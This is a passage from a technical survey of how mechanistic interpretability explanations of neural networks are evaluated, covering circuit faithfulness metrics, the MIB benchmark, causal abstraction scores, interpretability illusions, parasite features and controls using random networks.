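The pair h1 and h2 gets a faithfulness of 2 because it leaves out g, which normally subtracts 1. Any circuit that omits components working against the answer can score above 1 in the same way. Hanna and Mueller report a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit of learned features in Pythia-70M, so the circuit's bias toward one continuation was more than three times as strong as the full model's. Two of their circuits in a Gemma model scored far below 1, at 0.07 and 0.23.

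### How the test changes the score

Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation doubles two of the faithfulness scores in the table. It also changes the completeness of h1 and h2 from the best value to the worst, because g switches off when both neurons are at their mean of 0.5, which leaves y at 1. Changing the metric to record only whether y is at least 1 lowers the faithfulness of h1 and h2 under zero ablation from 2 to 1.

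Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation has to make:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- what to put in their place;
- at which token positions to intervene;
- whether to destroy the behaviour on a clean input or restore it on a corrupted one;
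- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made all the same choices.

The faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small depends on how the ablation is done. The published score of 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. The researchers who found the circuit specified which connections belong to it but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did replacing means with activations from source inputs. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means.

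Whether the averaging is done before or after dividing can matter just as much. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On the real circuit, dividing prompt by prompt also gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but misrepresents it on many individual prompts.

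Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers specified it, whether as a set of heads or a set of connections. The choice of replacement value depends on what the circuit should explain. Zeroing the heads outside the circuit also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must supply that information itself to reproduce the model's behavior. Replacing their outputs with means over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which ablation was used.

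### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed these choices so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a given algorithm. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, and the variable track adds questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the final scores come from a private test set.

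In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections by importance. The benchmark's software keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces the rest with activations from source inputs, and measures faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes. It then computes two areas, where k is the share of connections in the circuit:

- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f dk
- Circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f| dk

If f were 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0.5. CMD measures how closely the circuits match the model, and 0 is best. A higher CPR is better, so circuits that exaggerate the behaviour get better scores. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help performance, but not a test of faithfulness.

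The table gives CMD for three combinations of model and task. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. This column is for a network that the researchers trained to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
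| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP with source inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP with means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimised constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

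Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best overall. EAP-IG is the version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that averages gradients. Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. It is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

EAP with source inputs beats EAP with means in all three CMD columns. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because the search then uses the same kind of intervention as the test. The last column suggests that this circularity matters, since means did slightly better than source inputs on the known circuit. One network can't establish which ablation finds circuits more accurately, but this result gives reason to doubt that the lower CMD reflects a better explanation.

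CMD also barely reflects how well a method does on circuits small enough for a person to read. The area is measured over circuit size on a linear scale, so sizes below 1% of the connections make up only 1% of its width. Keeping none of the behaviour at those sizes adds only about 0.01 to a method's CMD. For example, the circuit ACDC found for completing a sentence with a later year has 68 connections, about 0.2% of those in GPT-2 small.

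The results are weaker on harder questions. In Llama-3.1, the best CMD was 0.01 for indirect objects and 0.18 for the harder set of science questions.

### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods and reached the highest CPR for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Its CPR was 2.43, meaning that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did.

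Another team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Its method had the lowest CMD on the easier science questions in Gemma-2, 0.03 compared with 0.04 for the best earlier methods. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for ordinary EAP. Arad and colleagues found no method that was clearly best, and they did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

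Arora and colleagues have since tested RelP, which treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants, on the five Llama-3.1 tasks. Its average CMD was 0.08, the same as ordinary EAP's, although they call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark. RelP did better than EAP on the harder science questions (0.15 compared with 0.18) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 compared with 0.11).

### Finding variables with learned features

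The other track scores methods by interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). When adding 17 + 25, for example, the algorithm carries a 1. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method has to find the part of the activations where such swaps have the predicted effect.

The next table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 as a percentage, averaged over layers. "Single coordinates" are the individual entries of the residual-stream vector. Mueller and colleagues call these neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

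| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Single coordinates | Sparse-autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, easier science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, but it is the only method here that learns its directions from the algorithm being tested. The comparison between features and coordinates is fairer, because the same training procedure selected both. The features did worse in all four rows, and across the benchmark they were no better than coordinates. Since training a sparse autoencoder takes extra computation, these results are a strong argument against using one to find a variable the researcher can already name. Learned features may still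 help people discover variables they had not thought of.

No method found a convincing carry variable, and the scores for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot separate.

The only team to enter this competition track added nonlinear functions to DAS. This raised average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%, but their version for the carry scored 53%, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function may itself learn to compute the variable, so the gains need further checks.

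### Networks with known answers

The scores for ordinary models compare outputs, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Checking the connections directly requires a network whose mechanism is known. In the benchmark's table, information flow routes scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as EAP-IG with blended inputs. Information flow routes does not intervene; it keeps a connection if the sender's output vector resembles the receiver's input. Its CMD on ordinary models was many times higher than EAP-IG's, so the two kinds of test can lead to very different conclusions about which method is better.

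Researchers can also avoid training altogether by using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so they know exactly which algorithm the network runs. Even so, the right circuit depends on the ablation. For example, one compiled network computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but replacing its value with the one from a source input changes nothing that the network uses, so the circuit can leave it out.

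This explains why ACDC scored low on compiled networks when it used source inputs. The original evaluation compared its results with the circuits that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuits that source inputs require, and found that ACDC had recovered both circuits perfectly. They found the same for two other search methods, which they had adapted to work on connections.

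In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems whose high-level explanations are well established. One is a simulated gas, in which the detailed model tracks particles and the high-level explanation is a gas law. Others include a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 microprocessor and a compiled transformer. For each system, they also made wrong versions of the explanation or the system, then checked which metrics gave a low error to valid pairs of system and explanation and a high error to invalid ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction separated valid from invalid pairs more reliably than those based on outputs, correlations or information content.

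Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average distance between the simple model H and the detailed model N after matching interventions:

CAE = E[D(H(do(i)), τ(N(do(j))))]

Here i is an intervention on the simple model, j is a matching intervention on the detailed one, τ translates detailed values into simple ones, and D measures distance. IIA compares only the final outputs, but CAE can compare intermediate variables as well. CAE also assigns random values to the variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they are irrelevant.

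Méloux and colleagues tested CAE and IIA on six small examples, each with a different hidden fault. CAE detected all six faults, while IIA detected two. When they stopped randomising the omitted variables, CAE missed two.

This check can also reject a useful explanation. The algorithm "A OR B" has no counterpart to g in the OR network, so CAE would count the effect of randomising g as an error, even though the algorithm is right about every variable it mentions. In one of the six examples, randomising the omitted variables also raised the error of the valid explanation, which made the fault harder to detect. The check is appropriate for a circuit that is supposed to contain everything relevant, but not for an algorithm that deliberately skips intermediate steps.

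For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. But in compiled transformers of increasing size, the number needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the error. If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, however large the network is.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score such as 87% doesn't show whether a circuit is good enough, or whether a random set of connections would have done as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, address this with three strict statistical tests:

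- *Equivalence*. On random inputs, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time.
- *Independence*. With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's score on an input should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- *Minimality*. Removing any connection should change the result more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled networks and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

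| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and about 50% of those in its later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections.

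The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit and the model, so a failure does not mean that the difference is large. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence for a circuit, since it means only that the test did not detect a difference. A poor circuit may pass when few inputs are tested, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

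They also found that removing a circuit can be a misleading test of its importance. For both tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from source inputs changed the result more than replacing all of the model's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Certificates

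A score from a limited number of interventions also has sampling error. Suppose each intervention gives a result between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average then lies within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this takes 738 tests.

The guarantee fails if the researcher stops testing when the results look good, so Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. Versions of these intervals that narrow faster when the results vary little reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

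The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail, then weight the results so that the average still reflects the original mix. This worked better for finding failures than for certifying an explanation that was already good. For one reduced MNIST network, it increased the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

Asiaee also certified circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each test restored a set of heads to their normal activations on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the lost logit difference this recovered. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. But a circuit with only the three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough to certify the same threshold.

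Both certificates can be correct because they concern only sufficiency. Like the neuron that completes "Nobel Peace", the name movers already carry what earlier heads computed, so the other ten heads may still matter.

The certificate covers the average of one score over one mix of inputs and interventions. In the GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee limited recovery to between 0 and 1, so a prompt on which the circuit greatly exaggerated the answer would count as perfect. The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In one MNIST experiment, when the interventions swapped half of the neurons, the estimated fidelity was 0.674 using a score that compared only the chosen digits and 0.578 using one that compared the probabilities.

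The error rate applies to a circuit chosen before the test. Someone who tests many circuits and reports the best needs wider intervals. Asiaee acknowledges that the certificate addresses how accurately researchers have estimated a quantity, not whether that quantity captures the network's causal structure.

### Comparing SHAP with interventions

Many attributions are computed without intervening on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested some of these on sparse-autoencoder features from the middle of GPT-2 small. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output separately with SHAP (a popular set of techniques for calculating Shapley values), Integrated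 Gradients, and a simpler gradient method.

They measured the effects of 116 of the features by changing them one at a time inside GPT-2 and recording the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The next table gives the correlation between the scores and these effects when the classifier was a small neural network.

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
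| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter for the language model's predictions.

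The result doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifier badly. The attributions describe the classifier, while the interventions test GPT-2, and the classifier may rely on features that have little effect on GPT-2's choice between the two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know whether the features matter to GPT-2. It is a good test of the common shortcut of explaining a classifier in place of the language model, but SHAP might do better if applied directly to GPT-2's logits.

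They also tried a test with a partly known answer, using 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, in 79% of comparisons SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, none large enough to stand out.

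## Explanations that pass the tests and may still be wrong

An explanation can score well for the wrong reason, even when a certificate guarantees that researchers have measured the score accurately. This can happen when the alignment map between network and algorithm is complicated, because the map itself can carry out the computation that researchers then attribute to the network.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

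An odd algorithm for x1 OR x2 first computes E, which is 1 if the two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. It then returns x1 if E is 1, and returns 1 otherwise. Its output is right for all four inputs, but nothing in the OR network checks whether its inputs are equal.

The network can pass a test for E all the same. Suppose the alignment map describes each hidden state by the pair (E, h1) instead of (h1, h2), with E = 1 whenever h1 = h2:

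| Input | (h1, h2) | (E, h1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The pairs in the last column all differ, so we can translate in both directions. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying E changes the base's pair from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This translates back into h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, and the network outputs 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because E is now 1 and x1 is 0. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1, even though the comparison of the inputs took place in the translation.

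Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very generally. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, as long as the replacement values come from other inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
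- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Because the activations then identify the input, a map can in effect recover the base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer and return activations that produce it.

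Their experiments used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps found the variables in the early layers of a three-layer network but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps were almost perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. With the most complex maps, even a network with random weights reached an IIA above 80%.

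They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, with an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. The models with 31 and 70 million weights never learn this task, but models of every size reached an IIA of 100% before any training. The 410-million-weight model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. When a swap makes a network give the right answers on a task it can't do, the map must be supplying the missing computation.

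The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with names absent from the training data, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to identify the order.

### Whether to allow only linear maps

A linear map can't make the OR network pass the test for E. When we copy one linear coordinate, the change in the activations depends only on the difference between source and base. That difference is the same for a swap from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as for one from (0, 1) to (1, 1). But the first swap has to raise the output from 0 to 1 and the second has to lower it from 1 to 0, and no single change to h1 and h2 does both.

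This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Evidence is also growing that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear search could miss it. Without the linear restriction, however, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers had earlier debated how powerful probes should be, without agreeing on an answer.

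One argument for linear maps is that the next layer usually begins with weighted sums, so it can read a linearly stored variable directly. The Pythia results also give linear maps some support, since the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy in the 410-million-weight model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that this map too had learned part of the task.

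Restricting the search to linear maps therefore assumes that networks store information linearly. This is a sensible default, because a simple map is less able to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. But if a linear search fails, the network may still store the variable in a nonlinear form.

### Directions that open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a different problem, which affects linear maps too. Their toy network copies its input x to its output y:

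h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2h2 + h3

Only h3 carries the input to the output. The neuron h1 has no connection to y, and h2 could affect y but is always 0. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h3 gives y = 5. Patching the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally gives the same result. Their sum is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But this patch works by turning on a pathway through h2 that the network never uses.

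They looked for this *interpretability illusion* in GPT-2 small, which uses the order of the names to identify the indirect object. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find two directions for this order, one in the hidden neurons of an MLP and one in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. These dimensions make up the *null space* of its output matrix. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated the directions that don't affect the name-mover heads' queries as the equivalent of this null space. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its normal value. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

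| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, and its effect was stronger than the original's.

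The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. These interventions often worked well, but they had almost no effect without the null-space part. An edit could therefore succeed by opening a new pathway through an MLP that plays no part in recalling the fact.

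### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that a faithful direction can have a large part in the null space, since nothing keeps the output of earlier layers out of it. In the toy network, even h3 has such a part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves y unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove this part and patch what is left, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

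The figure of 1.8 comes from patching with a shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. The toy network is a special case because y is a single number and only one direction affects it. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, which give the test more information.

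Wu and colleagues also argue that anyone who checked IIA would not have been misled by the MLP result. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their own replication. The logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components often share a task. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference could together reverse the answer.

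Wu and colleagues point out that the factual experiments trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction could succeed just by returning the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

Because its IIA is low, GPT-2's MLP is a poor example of a convincing but false alignment. Still, the contrast with patching the whole MLP is good evidence that the model does not use the MLP to carry the order of the names. Alternatively, two parts of the MLP could both carry the order and cancel each other out, much as the two effects of h1 cancel in the OR network. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but find it implausible, because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

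### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more general way for a linear map to mislead. They imagine an English language model that correctly follows singular subjects with "is" and plural ones with "are". They then add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map could use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along that halfway direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can change "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model gives women plural verbs.

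A *parasite feature* is a match of this kind, which joins a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. The idle neuron k = ReLU(x1), which fails the swap test on its own, shows how little this takes. A linear map can read the difference in k and write it to h1:

h1* = h1(b) + k(s) − k(b)

Here b is the base and s is the source. Since k always equals h1, the new value is h1(s), and the idle neuron now passes the test on all 16 pairs.

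The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which some reversible linear map can make such a connection. There must be a steering direction, along which activations beyond a threshold T always give one output and activations beyond −T always give the other. There must also be a different direction that separates the inputs into two groups at least D apart. Finally, the groups must be tight enough:

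gap / spread > (M + T) / D

M is the largest distance from zero to any activation along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold. The spread is the widest range within a group along the separating direction.

Suppose all activations lie at −3 or 3 on the steering direction, with T = 2, D = 4 and a spread of 0.2. Then M is 3 and the gap is 1, so the condition holds (5 > 1.25). A map that doubles differences as it transfers them will work. A swap between groups moves the activations by at least 8, enough to go from −3 to beyond 2. A swap within a group moves them by at most 0.4, too little to cross a threshold. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

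The proof also requires the network's output to match the algorithm's when there is no intervention, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The outputs match for addition but not in the gender example, where the unaltered model uses singular verbs for women. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover that example, although in experiments with Pythia-1B a trained map could still steer the verb by gender.

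### A carry that the model may not use

That parasite feature is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of a verb. The carry in two-digit addition is a more realistic case. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found no convincing carry variable in it. Sutter and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible map, which applies a rotation and then a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates.

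Copying the carry from a sum without one into a sum with one should lower the answer by 10. With the new map, such swaps worked well across several layers. Three checks at layer 20 suggest that this is a parasite feature:

- *Geometry*. Moving activations around the two-dimensional space showed that one direction separated sums with and without a carry, while a direction at right angles to it changed the answer by 10. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their usual outputs.
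- *Absurd targets*. Maps of the same type could use the carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes a sum by 7 because the last digits carry.
- *Ablation*. Removing the two-dimensional space lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of ±0.13.

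The absurd targets are the most persuasive check, because they show that success with a change of 10 is little evidence of how the model adds. The ablation result is weaker evidence because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, later components may compensate for the loss, so a small fall in accuracy does not prove that the space is unused. Accuracy also fell slightly more than it did after ablating typical random spaces.

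This does not rule out a carry variable in Llama, which may store one nonlinearly. It is also hard to define what makes two directions "unrelated". Sutter and colleagues suggest that two directions are unrelated if they represent unrelated concepts in the training data, or if moving along one does not affect how the other steers the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but it is less clear that a carry and a change of 10 do, so the conclusion about addition depends on the experiments.

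### When several explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explanations ever leave just one candidate. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the available evidence is compatible with more than one value.

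Two different algorithms match the OR network with an IIA of 1. The first computes "A OR B", where A and B stand for h1 and h2. The second, "add, then cap at 1", computes S = x1 + x2 and then Y = min(S, 1), where S stands for h1 + h2. After any swap of S, the network outputs S − ReLU(S − 1), which equals min(S, 1).

Having more than one description is harmless here, because S is the sum of A and B, and the two descriptions agree wherever both apply. It becomes a problem if someone uses the descriptions on untested inputs. A third algorithm, "take the larger input", also has an IIA of 1 when the inputs are 0 or 1. But on the input (0.4, 0.4), it predicts 0.4, while the network outputs 0.8, as "add, then cap at 1" predicts.

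Having several explanations that fit also causes trouble when each is presented as complete. On the input (1, 1), h1 alone and h2 alone are equally faithful circuits under zero ablation. Someone who found only the first might expect disabling h1 to remove the behaviour, but it would not. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

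Researchers can narrow the set of explanations that pass the tests in two ways. They can use more varied interventions, which can separate explanations that agree on the existing tests. They can also restrict the kinds of explanation they accept, for example by allowing only linear maps. Because a restriction removes candidates without adding evidence, they should report it as an assumption.

Some researchers believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm. *Dead Salmons* doesn't dispute this, but argues that these researchers still need evidence to single out that algorithm. Rival explanations are harmless in practice if they make the same predictions about every input and intervention that matters to the person using them.

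### Dead salmon and random networks

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. Similarly, in interpretability, attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

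*Dead Salmons* therefore recommends comparing every result with what the same method finds when there should be nothing to find. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only those in one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the network. If 20 controls all score lower than the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Many of these controls require no retraining of the network, and some take a single forward pass or less. Controls for a learned alignment map take more work, because a fair comparison requires training a new map for each one. In the Pythia results, for example, the map reached 100% on random networks only after it had been trained on them.

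Testing the method on random networks would expose that kind of overly flexible map, but it might not expose a parasite feature. A trained language model has learned to distinguish men from women and singular verbs from plural ones, whereas a random network may have no direction that reliably steers verbs. The better control is to train the same kind of map towards an absurd target, as Sutter and colleagues did with addition.

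Testing on new inputs also catches only some errors. It exposed the nonlinear maps that depended on particular names, but the effect of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction persisted on new names and sentence templates. In another *Parasite Features* experiment, a map used a review's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. The map still worked on words absent from training, making the target judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the alternative.

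Researchers studying a learned direction should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it, and remove the direction to test whether the network needs it. They should compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. If removing the learned direction has little effect, they should repeat the test with likely backup components held at their normal values, since self-repair could otherwise hide the direction's role.

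*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from these requirements because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. A researcher can reasonably use a flexible map to look for a carry variable, but needs the controls before claiming that the model uses it.
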